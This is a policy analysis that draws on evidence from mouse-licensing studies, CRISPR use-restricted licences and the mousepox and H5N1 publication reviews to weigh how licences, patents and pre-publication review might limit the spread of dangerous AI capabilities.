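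The table breaks this down. An asterisk marks estimates that could easily be due to chance.

| Citations to the affected articles | Change |
|---|---|
| All | +30% |
| In the first three years after the initial two | +22% |
| In later years | +43% |
| By lab heads who had not cited the article before | +38% |
| By lab heads who had | +13%* |
| With subject keywords new to that mouse | +26% |
| With keywords already linked to it | −8%* |

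Most of the growth came from newcomers, and much of it was on new subjects. This makes sense if the licensing terms mainly discouraged labs that weren't already using the mouse. Labs that had the mouse and had come to some arrangement could carry on, but a lab with a speculative idea from another field would look at the paperwork and try something else.

The two agreements also had different effects. Scientists could already get OncoMice from the Jackson Laboratory, so the 1999 agreement mainly removed the fear of a later claim on their inventions. Citations in applied journals rose 57%, with no clear change in basic journals. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and the growth in citations after their agreement was in basic research. This contrast fits well with the different barriers the agreements removed, but it rests on only 28 Cre-lox articles.

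The affected mice may have been becoming more popular even without the agreements, which is the main concern with any such comparison. Lecture slides by Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*, check for this by estimating a separate trend for those mice. The trend is close to zero, which is reassuring. With it included, the effect of the agreements starts at about 14.5%, barely distinguishable from chance, and grows by roughly 5% a year.

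Another limit, which no check on trends can remove, is that some of the scientists who took up Cre-lox mice would otherwise have worked on knock-out mice. Because so few mice were affected, this switching would hardly change the comparison group's numbers, but total research would have grown by less than the citations to the affected mice did. The study is therefore good evidence that access terms change what scientists work on, but weaker evidence about their effect on how much scientists discover overall.

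### Why scientists kept making new mice

The final version of the study, by Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016), found no fall in the supply of new Cre-lox mice and OncoMice after the agreements. The standard argument for patents is that people invent less when others can use their inventions freely, which implies that the supply should have fallen.

Murray and colleagues have a model of why openness might even help. Suppose a scientist who has an idea wants to take the obvious next step with probability α, and the step then succeeds with probability p. If nobody else knows the idea, it advances with probability αp. If it is open, there is a further chance, φ, that someone else picks it up when the first scientist does not, and the probability becomes

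[α + (1 − α)φ]p.

With made-up values of α = 0.5, p = 0.4 and φ = 0.5, the chance of progress rises from 20% to 30%. Making the first mouse is then more worthwhile, because somebody is more likely to use it.

A simpler explanation is that academics make mice to publish papers, and the agreements did not reduce that reward. DuPont also kept its commercial rights. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion, 2010), a companion paper that compares Cre-lox with knock-out mice, reports that the Cre-lox agreement did not seem to affect company patenting.

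But both tools already existed by then, so the study could not detect a company that saw the pressure on DuPont in 1999 and decided not to fund the next Cre-lox. The finding is about people who use a tool to make variants, and it doesn't show that people would invent tools without being paid.

### Patents, contracts and materials

DuPont was unusual because companies rarely enforced their patent rights against academics, as BioCentury's *New model for academic licensing* noted at the time of the first agreement. Evidence from other patents is therefore a useful check, and it is mixed.

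Murray and Stern (2007), in *Do formal intellectual property rights hinder the free flow of scientific knowledge?*, compared citations to papers before and after the discoveries in them were patented. Their sample was 340 articles from *Nature Biotechnology*, 169 of which described something that the authors also patented. The patents were granted about three years after publication. Citations to these 169 articles then fell by 9 to 17% relative to the other articles, and the decline grew with time.

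The patented articles were more popular to begin with, and popular articles might lose popularity faster. That explanation is less likely because Murray and Stern got similar results when they used only the patented articles, whose patents came at different times. The study still covers only one journal in one field, and scientists may sometimes use a patented method without citing it, to avoid drawing attention.

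In 2013 the economist Heidi Williams found a larger effect for Celera, a company that raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. Celera's contracts made companies pay for commercial use of some gene sequences for at most two years, until the public project had sequenced the same genes. Even so, Williams estimated that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30%. Those genes might have attracted less interest anyway, although Williams used several comparisons to reduce this problem.

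Bhaven Sampat and Williams then looked at actual gene patents in a 2019 study and found no important effect on follow-on work. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others, so whether a gene was patented depended partly on luck. They needed these methods because patented genes had attracted more interest even before they were patented. The result is an average over many genes, so it could hide the effects of a few patents whose owners enforced them aggressively.

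These findings can be reconciled if the legal right matters much less than whether the owner controls something the user cannot do without. Anyone could read a patented gene sequence in a public database and start work, and the owner would probably never find out. Celera's customers, however, had to agree to a contract to get its data, and a scientist who wanted a Cre-lox mouse needed an actual mouse. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits what scientists said in surveys.

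John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed American biomedical researchers for a 2005 article. About 1% of the academics reported that a patent had delayed a project by more than a month, and none had abandoned one because of a patent. Only about 5% regularly checked whether anyone had patented what they were using. Getting materials was a much bigger problem. The last time they asked another lab for a material, 19% of academics and 30% of industry scientists did not get it. Whether the material was patented made no clear difference. Refusals were more common when the two labs were competitors, when the material was hard to provide, or when its owner had business interests.

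The survey probably misses some of the harm from patents, because people who thought a field was closed cannot report the projects they never considered. In the mouse study, the Cre-lox agreement changed both the legal terms and the supply of mice, so the 47% rise in citations to those mice reflects both changes. The OncoMouse figure of 27% is a better guide to the effect of legal terms alone.

### Secrecy and money inside universities

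Commercial interests are only one reason that academics withhold data and materials from each other. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed geneticists for a 2002 study. Of those who had asked other academics for data or materials behind a published paper, 47% had been refused at least once in three years. Academics refused about 10% of such requests, and 28% of geneticists said they had been unable to confirm published work as a result.

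Among geneticists who admitted withholding something, 80% cited the effort of providing it. Many wanted to protect a junior colleague's chance to publish (64%) or their own (53%). Only 12% of geneticists admitted refusing any request, so either a few people refuse very often or some underreported their refusals. The reasons they gave may be unreliable too.

Scientists can lose out by sharing their materials. In 1983 researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris isolated the virus now called HIV and sent samples to Robert Gallo's laboratory at the US National Cancer Institute. Gallo's team then announced a related virus and a blood test, for which the United States got a patent. The French government sued, and the dispute took almost two years to settle. Murray and Stern report later findings that Gallo's initial results came entirely from the French samples, perhaps through accidental contamination.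 The case may well have made other scientists more hesitant to share samples.

The evidence on mission drift is less alarming than critics of Bayh-Dole expected. Pierre Azoulay, Waverly Ding and Toby Stuart followed 3,862 academic life scientists and found that those who patented later published more. In earlier work, which Murray and Stern summarise, the same researchers found that a burst of papers usually came before a patent application. Patents seem to follow good discoveries more than they replace ordinary science. But Azoulay and colleagues also found signs that patenting scientists moved towards subjects of commercial interest. They adjusted for existing differences between patenting scientists and others, but it is hard to adjust fully for scientists who had just found something marketable and would have pursued it even without a patent.

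Norway provides a sharper test of whether money motivates academic inventors. Until 2003, its professors owned their inventions. A new law then gave universities ownership and left the inventor about a third of the income. Hans Hvide and Benjamin Jones compared university researchers with other Norwegians and found that the researchers' rates of patenting and of starting companies both fell by about half. Norway's universities were also new to handling inventions, and their inexperience may explain some of the fall, but a drop that large suggests that the smaller rewards mattered too.

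Many mouse scientists who had objected to DuPont's terms began to patent their own work. Murray and Stern found that these scientists rarely used the patents to charge high prices. Some wanted to use them in bargaining with colleagues or sponsors, and others wanted to stop someone else from patenting the same work. This changed how academics behaved, though arguably in defence of their old habits.

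Harvard's part in the case is a clearer warning, because a university whose job includes spreading knowledge licensed a basic research tool to one company, DuPont, which then decided how cancer researchers everywhere could use it. Harvard could not change the terms without DuPont's agreement.

### When wider use is the harm

All of these studies count more follow-on work as a benefit. If the discovery is a dangerous capability, the same 30% is spillover, and a lab would want terms like DuPont's precisely because they keep people out. (They would keep out people working on defences as well, a cost like the one Gross found for wartime secrecy orders.)

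The finding about newcomers probably still holds for AI capabilities, where wider use may be a harm rather than a benefit. Strict terms mostly stopped people the finder did not know, who had purposes the finder had not thought of, and those are the users a worried lab should most want to stop. The finding also means that a lab cannot list all of a method's future uses before opening it up, which is a problem for licences that ban particular uses.

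However, DuPont's terms deterred people with employers, lawyers and reputations, and even many of them were not very worried. "Most of us do go ahead and do our thing with the mice," a professor at Davis told CBS News. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence agency would worry about a licence even less, so the mouse figures probably overstate how well a licence would deter the people a lab fears.

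The size of the effect is a problem as well. If open access raises use by 30%, restoring the old terms would cut it by about 23%. For medical research that is a serious loss. For a catastrophic risk it is a small gain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 groups use a method and each independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%.

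With 770 groups it is still 54%. To reduce it to 1%, a lab would have to limit the method to about ten groups, which is restricted access rather than ordinary licensing. A licence that keeps out a quarter of users makes more sense for harms that add up gradually, such as spam, where having a quarter fewer spammers is an improvement.

The agreements' effect on citations was about twice as large in the later years as in the first few. The effects of an AI release would also take time to appear, so a lab that sees little misuse after a year has learned less than it might think, especially if the misuse requires new skills or collaborators. AI researchers work much faster than mouse geneticists, who have to wait for mice to breed, so the delay would be shorter, but there is no reason to expect it to vanish.

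Mice are harder to copy than gene sequences, and that difference may be the most practical lesson. Once people can copy a discovery from a page, a patent does little to stop them. A lab that published a dangerous training method and relied on a patent to control its use would be in roughly the same position as the owner of a gene patent. A lab that keeps a model on its own servers is closer to DuPont before 1998, because users have to get access from the lab. This protection lasts only while substitutes are slow to make. Making a substitute mouse took at least 18 months, while rivals tend to trail the leading AI models by only four to eight months.

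Two results are much harder to apply in reverse. Academics went on making new mice after access became easier, but a lab can't infer from this whether restricting a dangerous tool would slow the invention of the next one. In Norway, professors lost two-thirds of their invention income, and most had no rival employer offering to restore it. If a lab tried to slow the spread of a risky capability by cutting what its staff earn from it, its researchers would usually have such an offer, and would take the method with them if they left.

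## Licences that forbid harmful uses, for gene editing and for AI models

DuPont restricted its mice to make money from them. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, licenses a newer genetic tool and forbids some uses because it considers them harmful. A use-restricted licence permits the use of an invention except for listed purposes. Many AI developers now release models under similar terms but have much less power to enforce them.

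### What the Broad Institute forbids

Scientists adapted CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, into a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place. Broad manages important patents on its use in the cells of people, animals and plants. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) describes two of Broad's early licences. In 2014 the drug company Editas Medicine got exclusive rights to develop human treatments and agreed not to edit human embryos, eggs or sperm, or to engineer animal organs for transplant into people. In 2016 the seed company Monsanto accepted three other bans. *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, by Broad's chief business officer, Rozen, gives the reasons for these three.

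| Forbidden use | Concern |
|---|---|
| Gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild species | They could disrupt ecosystems |
| Sterile seeds | Farmers would have to buy new seed every year |
| Changing tobacco plants to sell more tobacco | Smoking causes cancer, heart disease and many other illnesses |
| Human germline editing, which changes embryos, eggs or sperm | Later generations inherit the changes |

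All four bans remain in Broad's policies. The Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems* rules out human germline editing, and its *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations* repeats the farming bans. Broad has granted more than 200 non-exclusive licences since 2014 and also offers joint licences with other patent owners. Seed World reports that the joint licences with Pioneer, a seed company now called Corteva, exclude gene drives and tobacco for human use. MilliporeSigma, a laboratory supplier, says its joint licences with Broad exclude clinical germline editing.

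The bans probably cost Broad little money. Nobody had ever sold sterile seeds, for example, although companies had known of the idea for decades. Guerrini and colleagues note that licensees usually expect a discount for accepting a ban, so an owner would have to give up much more if its technology's most profitable use were also the most dangerous.

### What makes a ban enforceable

Nobody may use a patented invention without the owner's permission, so a ban can apply to people who never signed a licence. Guerrini and colleagues add that courts can enforce licences but not most professional guidelines, and that the owner can write penalties into a licence. The owner can also act without waiting for a legislature to agree.

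These threats work best on a licensee with something to lose. Five days after American regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy in December 2023, its maker, Vertex, paid Editas $50 million upfront for a licence, according to BioSpace's *Ongoing CRISPR Patent Dispute Complicates Licensing but Hasn’t Deterred Gene-Editing Investment*. A company with an approved drug would be foolish to risk it for a use the licence forbids, but a clinic with no other product and little money has less to fear.

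The patent owner must also be willing to sue, because owners have to enforce their own patents. Scheinerman and Sherkow (2021), in *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents*, write that damages in major American patent cases now routinely exceed $1 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit is serious if the owner would follow through. But there is no known case of anyone enforcing a ban on a particular use of CRISPR. This may be because the bans deter people, or because few people wanted to do what they forbid.

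The best-known person to edit human embryos for a pregnancy is He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. No patent owner stopped him. The Chinese authorities punished him severely, according to Feeney, Cockbain and Sterckx in *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing*. Undark (2026) names three start-ups that reportedly wanted to edit embryos for pregnancies. Two have since closed, citing money problems and internal conflict, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Broad's refusal to license such work may have put off investors, but so would the medical risks and widespread legal bans.

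### Expiry, borders and rival owners

A patent lasts 20 years from the date the application is filed. Several of the University of California's rival CRISPR patents expire in March 2033, according to the Medical Research Council's *Caribou Limited Use Label License*. Guerrini and colleagues see expiry as an advantage, since a temporary ban gives governments time to write laws. If governments don't use that time, a gene drive forbidden in 2032 could be free of patent restrictions a few years later.

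A patent also applies only in the country that granted it. By late 2020, Broad had 31 CRISPR patents granted or allowed in the United States and 33 in Europe but only three in China, according to the Broad Institute's *For journalists* (2025). Someone planning a forbidden use can look for a country with no patent, or choose an older gene-editing method that the CRISPR patents do not cover.

Rival patent owners could undermine a ban by licensing uses that Broad forbids. The dispute over who invented CRISPR editing in animal and plant cells is unresolved. The American patent board ruled for Broad again in March 2026, but the law firm WSGR expects that settling the claims of two other companies, ToolGen and Sigma-Aldrich, could take several more years.

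Having two owners of the patents has probably made the bans stronger so far. Broad says a company may need licences from both, in which case either can block a project. Caribou, which licenses the University of California's patents, also forbids germline editing and gene drives. Gene-edited mice sold by Britain's Medical Research Council come with both sets of terms. Caribou lets a buyer pass a mouse on only in limited circumstances, and a copy of the terms has to go with it.

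Feeney and colleagues object that these bans are voluntary, so an owner can drop one when it becomes expensive. Broad's policy ties its restrictions to "current scientific knowledge and societal consensus", both of which can change. Scheinerman and Sherkow add that the public has little say in what the owners forbid. This lack of public input matters less for germline editing, which most countries with a policy prohibit, than it would for a use people disagree about.

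### Behavioural clauses in AI licences

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed that AI developers use licences to forbid harmful uses of their systems. The best-known examples are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) studied 308 licences built with an online tool that has ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. The most common clauses forbid deceiving people, breaking the law and creating malware.

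People chose clauses about war, death and injury least often. McDuff and colleagues think this was because it was hard to imagine a text generator causing such harms. These licences are therefore a poor match for the dangers that most worry safety-focused labs, although the malware clause would cover some of those dangers.

The licences spread quickly. In September 2022, 0.54% of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, had an open RAIL licence, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) reports that RAIL licences covered 24.0% of licensed models by January 2024. McDuff and colleagues put the share at 12.1% in May 2025. If that is also a share of licensed models, the number of models with RAIL licences still rose, from about 42,000 to 79,000, because the site had grown.

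By then, several major families of open-weight models had behavioural restrictions, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and some of DeepSeek's models. Meta forbids harassment and threats, and Google forbids content that encourages hatred. But Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi came with ordinary open-source licences, which do not restrict how people use a model. A user who dislikes Meta's terms can switch to Qwen in an afternoon, which is easier than it would be for a drug company to replace CRISPR.

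AI licences also have a weaker legal basis than gene-editing licences, which rely on patents. A patent covers everyone who uses the invention, even if they haven't agreed to any terms. A licence for model weights relies on contract or copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects weights.

### How the restrictions disappear

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced what happens to licence terms when programmers build applications with a model. They collected licence data on about 1.6 million models and selected 9,112 popular ones. They then searched for the models' names in Python programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They excluded programs that only mentioned a model in a comment by analysing the code's structure to check that it ran the model. This left about 136,000 projects using 6,999 models.

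Next, they compared each model's licence with the project's and counted a violation when the two were incompatible. Many AI licences require anyone who builds on a model to pass on its restrictions, so a project that used such a model but had an ordinary open-source licence itself counted as a violation.

Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5%) were licence violations. In 85% of these, a project replaced an AI licence with a permissive one, which lets people do almost anything with the software. Projects kept an AI licence in only 0.4% of links from models that had one. They kept copyleft licences, an older type that requires people to share modified software on the same terms, in 25.3% of cases.

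Many projects probably contain only code that downloads the model from Hugging Face, where the original terms still apply, so these numbers do not mean that a third of the projects misused a model. The violation rate also depends heavily on the rules used to judge it. An earlier study's rules flagged only 1.1% of the links, and the European Union's rules flagged 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues say such rules miss the special restrictions in AI licences.

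The 0.4% matters more, because someone who reads only the project's licence will not learn that the model's developer has forbidden anything. Most of the violations look like carelessness, since a different licence would have fixed 86.4% of them. Restrictions can also disappear earlier, when someone adapts one model to make another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that licences tend to become more permissive from one generation of a model family to the next.

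A developer has to discover misuse before enforcing the terms. McDuff and colleagues point out that software can detect whether a program uses a model but may not reveal what the program is for. They suggest public complaint systems and hidden marks in a model's output. They add that, because misuse is so hard to trace, some developers may look for ways to weaken their models in certain subjects to help keep users within the terms.

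A website can enforce a licence by removing a model, without going to court. Hugging Face removed models related to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023, and *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that its staff cited the underlying project's licence when explaining a removal. The removals were quick, but the models were politically embarrassing rather than dangerous. Removing a model also does nothing about copies people have already downloaded. Even companies that host their own models struggle to enforce their terms, judging by the reported scale of distillation in China.

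### Patenting a method that halves training costs

Suppose a safety team discovers a training method that halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so that a leading model costs $50 million to train instead of $100 million (both figures are invented). The lab would like responsible companies, and no one else, to use the method.

If a lab applies for a patent, it has to describe the method well enough for a skilled person to use it. The Patent Office normally publishes the application after 18 months. The lab can ask the office to wait until it grants the patent, but only by giving up patent protection abroad. Either way, once the description is published, anyone willing to ignore the patent can use the method.

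The lab loses more by publishing if the method would otherwise have stayed secret for longer. If the average head start is eight months, the method would have had about a 10% chance of staying secret for 18 months. If the average is ten years, the chance is 86%. A patent therefore does the most damage when few others are close to the discovery.

In return, the lab gets a right that secrecy would not give it, because even a company that works out the method independently needs the lab's permission to use it. But this right is hard to enforce, because training happens inside private data centres. If a rival's model is cheap, the lab cannot tell by using it whether this method or something else is the reason.

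A simple calculation shows the problem. If a court orders the rival to pay a royalty, the royalty is unlikely to exceed the $50 million saved. Let q be the chance that the lab detects the infringement and wins. The rival's expected payment is then at most q × $50 million, which is less than the saving unless detection and victory are certain. American courts can triple the damages for deliberate infringement, which raises the maximum to $150 million. Copying is then a bad bet only if

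q × 150 > 50,

or q is greater than one third. For a method that leaves no visible trace, q could easily be 5%. A court could also order the rival to stop using the method, but only after the lab had found out about it.

A ban on particular uses is even harder to apply to this method, because it makes every model cheaper to train, whether someone later uses the model for medicine or for hacking. The lab would have to track each model to its users, which labs already fail to do under AI licences.

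### A confidential licence under audit

Alternatively, the lab could keep the method secret and license it to four other labs. Each would promise to use the method only in named data centres and only for models that pass agreed safety tests. An independent auditor would inspect training code and computer logs. Kevin Esvelt, a scientist at MIT, proposed using gene-drive patents in a similar way, by enforcing them against academics who do not disclose their research plans and the safety issues. Such conditions cover how carefully people work, which is easier to check than every purpose they might have.

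The audit makes up for the patent's greatest weakness. An auditor who can read the training code has a good chance of noticing that a lab used the method on an unapproved model. The licence could also require labs to give auditors access. METR's access to Anthropic depends on the company's consent, but a licensee that refused an audit would lose the right to use the method.

Sharing the method makes a leak more likely, though. Suppose 20 people at each lab need to know it, and each has a 99% chance of keeping quiet for a year. By Conjecture's formula, the chance of no leak is 82% with one lab and 37% with five. An auditor can inspect a data centre but cannot easily see what an employee tells a friend or takes to a new job. For example, Beam Therapeutics, which licenses gene-editing patents from Broad, claims that a former scientist stole confidential information and used it to develop a rival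 treatment at another company (Wu, 2026, *Beam sues 2 biotechs, alleging theft of base editing trade secrets*). Serapha Bio, which licensed that treatment, denies the allegations.

The licence also does not bind anyone who discovers the method independently. If the head start is eight months, the labs might spend most of it negotiating the contract. Competition authorities could object too, because five leading companies would share a large cost advantage over smaller rivals. If the lab fears a race between the leading companies, licensing the method to them would make the problem worse.

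A confidential licence could therefore limit misuse by outsiders when rediscovery is slow and a few well-secured labs are the only users who matter. A patent licence that bans harmful uses is better suited to an invention that others are about to publish, that leaves visible traces in a product, and that mostly appeals to companies with assets in countries where the patent applies. The training method doesn't leave such traces, so it meets at most the other two conditions. If the lab has no particular reason to share the method, withholding it would be safer than either licence.

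### When dangerous discoveries bring in money

A lab that earns money from dangerous discoveries has a reason to look for more of them. If the lab in this example charged half of what each licensee saved, it would receive $100 million each time all four trained a new model. Its managers might then give the most money to safety projects that seemed likely to produce another such method. Evidence from Norway suggests that this concern is serious. University researchers there patented about half as much after their share of the income fell.

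Feeney and colleagues describe a slower effect, in which payment weakens people's other reasons for doing the right thing. They point to Stanford, which licensed its early gene-splicing patents largely to serve the public, and to how American academics became much more comfortable with exclusive rights and commercial use over the following decades. Many other things changed in that time, so this is weak evidence that licence income caused the shift.

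The objection is strongest for a nonprofit or a small research group that sells no models, because licence fees could quickly become its main income. A company that sells models already profits from a cheaper training method by using it, so fees would change its incentives less. Fee income would also make it harder for either kind of organisation to keep strict conditions, since licensees would pay more for a licence without them.

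The lab could charge only enough to cover the audits, or give any surplus to an independent fund. Either would remove most of the financial temptation and would also test whether the lab was licensing the method for safety, since a lab that mainly wanted the money would have little reason to agree.

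## Mousepox and bird flu: reviewing dangerous biology before publication

Licences limit how people use a discovery they already know about. In biology the knowledge itself can be dangerous, so scientists and governments have tried reviewing results before publication. Australian researchers who had accidentally made a mouse virus far more deadly held an informal review before 2001. In 2011 an official American board reviewed two papers on bird flu and asked the researchers to remove details, then reversed its decision a few months later.

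### The mousepox decision

Every few years, mice overrun Australia's grain farms. In the 1990s Ron Jackson, of a pest-control research centre in Canberra, and Ian Ramshaw, an immunologist at the Australian National University, were trying to engineer a virus that would make mice infertile. They used mousepox, which does not harm people. *Designer Bugs* (Cohen, 2002) reports that in January 1998 an altered version killed mice that should have survived it. By November the researchers knew that it could also kill vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so they had to consider whether someone could alter smallpox in the same way and make the vaccine ineffective.

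The researchers had partly foreseen the result. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mousepox Case Study*, two committees reviewed the project before it began, and the researchers mentioned a small chance of creating a virus lethal to mice. By Jackson's account, neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment. Nobody seems to have asked what the results might teach someone working with a different virus.

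Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues and two authorities on smallpox, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the work. Jackson and Ramshaw also told Australia's defence department. The head of CSIRO, the national science agency, contacted the government, which did not object because the research had not violated the treaty banning biological weapons. Treaty compliance was a weak test, because research can comply and still be dangerous to publish. The *Journal of Virology* published the paper in February 2001, more than two years after the result in vaccinated mice.

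The main reason for publishing was to warn people. GMWatch's *killer virus sparks bioweapon fears* quotes Jackson as wanting scientists to know that "it is not difficult to create severe organisms". *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains that the government had a similar concern that another group might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Jackson also pointed out that four earlier papers had described related results.

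In *Cutting edge*, Seamark (2001), as chief executive of the research centre, explained its decision to choose "total disclosure" and run a public awareness campaign, although it expected to anger the public and worry its sponsors. Ansley reported in the New Zealand Herald that Seamark also urged arms-control negotiators to take up the discovery.

### What followed publication

Some critics thought that information about how to manipulate smallpox could only endanger people. Other scientists at the same institution argued that Jackson and Ramshaw could have predicted the result and should never have done the experiment. If so, specialists learned little from the paper that they could not have worked out themselves. But it could still help people who were able to use the idea and would not have thought of it, the group Shevlane and Dafoe worry about most. Lewis and colleagues consider mousepox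 a serious case because the worst outcome would be a smallpox epidemic that vaccines could not stop. They argue that "raising the alarm" must bring a larger benefit to justify publishing a result like this.

Some experts credited the mousepox paper with showing that a vaccine alone was not enough and with prompting work on drugs against smallpox. The United States approved the first of these drugs in 2018, seventeen years after the paper. The anthrax letters of October 2001 also brought a great deal of money into the field, so it is hard to say how much the paper contributed.

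There is no public record of anyone using the finding to make a weapon. This is only weak evidence that publishing was safe, because anyone who wanted to misuse the finding would first have needed the smallpox virus, and the only declared stocks are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

Openness caused trouble for the researchers themselves. Ramshaw mentioned the forthcoming paper to *New Scientist*, which prepared a story that Jackson thought sensational. The Federation of American Scientists reports that CSIRO stopped giving interviews after the publicity and later ended the project before it was complete. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of other researchers who got a surprising and possibly dangerous result, destroyed their virus stocks and published nothing. If those stories are true, those researchers avoided this trouble, but nobody else could learn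 from their results.

### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, separately produced versions that spread through the air between mammals. Both teams did this deliberately, to find out whether the virus could evolve to spread this way. Fouchier called his result "very bad news" when he presented it at a conference in Malta that September, before anyone had reviewed it for security risks.

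Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority over publication. In December it unanimously recommended that the journals print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

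In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, but it lasted about a year. In February, after a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO), 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication. NSABB met again in March to consider revised papers. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's, after further revision, by 12 votes to 6.

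The majority thought nobody could use the revised papers to cause harm in the near future. Fouchier had clarified that animals infected through the air did not die from the virus. The majority also thought that the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous strains, and that other countries might stop sharing information if the United States appeared to be keeping it from them.

The six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper thought someone could soon misuse it. They also doubted its benefits, because natural viruses might evolve differently and existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread. Both sides had read the same paper and heard the same classified briefing. If the board had required unanimity, as Conjecture does of its project members, the minority would have determined its advice.

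The health secretary accepted the board's advice in April, and the papers appeared in May and June. The Dutch government had meanwhile required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and got one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the government could demand a licence.

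### Why redaction failed

New evidence was only part of the reason for the reversal. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that officials "found out they couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international system for sending the redacted details to the people who needed them, and no agency wanted to run one.

The journals had agreed to consider shortened papers only if flu researchers and health officials could get the full results. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) records that the government began looking for a way to provide that access after the first recommendation. The government had not found one by the March meeting.

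American law made the task harder. Since 1985, US policy has been to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify the exceptions. Classified details could go only to people with security clearances, but many of the people monitoring H5N1 worked in Asia and Africa. If the details were withheld but not classified, sending them to a scientist abroad might require an export licence. If the government held them, someone might be able to request them under freedom-of-information law.

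It was also too late to keep the main result secret. Fouchier had announced it at the conference, and colleagues, journal staff and reviewers knew more of the details. Lewis and colleagues warn that secrecy imposed this late can backfire, because an attacker can learn what to look for from a public argument about which details are too dangerous to print.

In March, the board again asked the government to create a system for controlled access. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that its recommendations had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

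Later that year the board named four features that could justify restricting a bird flu paper:

- The research makes a virus more dangerous, for example by helping it to spread.
- The harm could come soon.
- Vaccines, drugs or other defences are missing or inadequate.
- Someone could misuse the findings with little further information and with skills and equipment that are easy to get.

The board thought a paper could warrant restriction without having all four features. One feature could be decisive. If a virus was dangerous enough, for example, it might matter less how soon someone could use it. The board also acknowledged that such decisions depend on "informed but subjective judgments", as its own divided vote had shown.

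### From finished papers to proposed projects

In 2007 the board had proposed a system for overseeing risky research, and it was still waiting for an official response when the bird flu papers arrived. The government published its first policy on 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the papers. The policy covered "dual-use research of concern", meaning research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm.

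| Year | Main change in US policy |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Funding agencies review their research on 15 dangerous organisms and toxins |
| 2014 | Universities and other institutions have to review such research themselves |
| 2017 | The health department reviews projects that might create a pandemic virus before it funds them |
| 2024 | A single policy replaces the earlier three and covers more organisms |
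| 2026 | A new policy covers all organisms and bans federal funding for the most dangerous work |

Officials have more options when they review an experiment before it starts, because they can still change or refuse it. Once the paper is finished, they are left arguing over which facts to withhold. But early review depends on predicting results, and accidental ones like the mousepox result are hard to predict. The 2012 list did not include mousepox.

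The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives an organism new properties that make it more harmful.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 20 July 2026. It prohibits funding for research that is likely to make an organism more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the consequences for society could be serious. Those consequences can include an information hazard. If a project might have such a result but is not likely to, a new independent body must review it first. Scientists must also declare in writing whether each proposal falls into either category.

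The policy requires a scientist who unexpectedly gets a prohibited result to stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Someone who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose existing grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

Under this rule, Jackson and Ramshaw would probably have had to stop in January 1998, before they tested vaccinated mice, and their warning would have lacked its most important part. Under a rule that made them pause until someone approved the next experiment, they might still have run that test.

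The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue their guidance and the review system is running.

### How often review changed anything

The board had to judge papers in only two cases in its first ten years, according to *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014). The first was the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, which the board quickly cleared for publication in 2005, and the second was the bird flu papers. Each case involved two papers, and all four eventually appeared without the kind of redaction the board had proposed in 2011.

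By early 2023, the health department had also reviewed only three proposed projects under its 2017 guidance. A separate funding pause from 2014 to 2017 affected about 20 projects, and officials let around half resume early.

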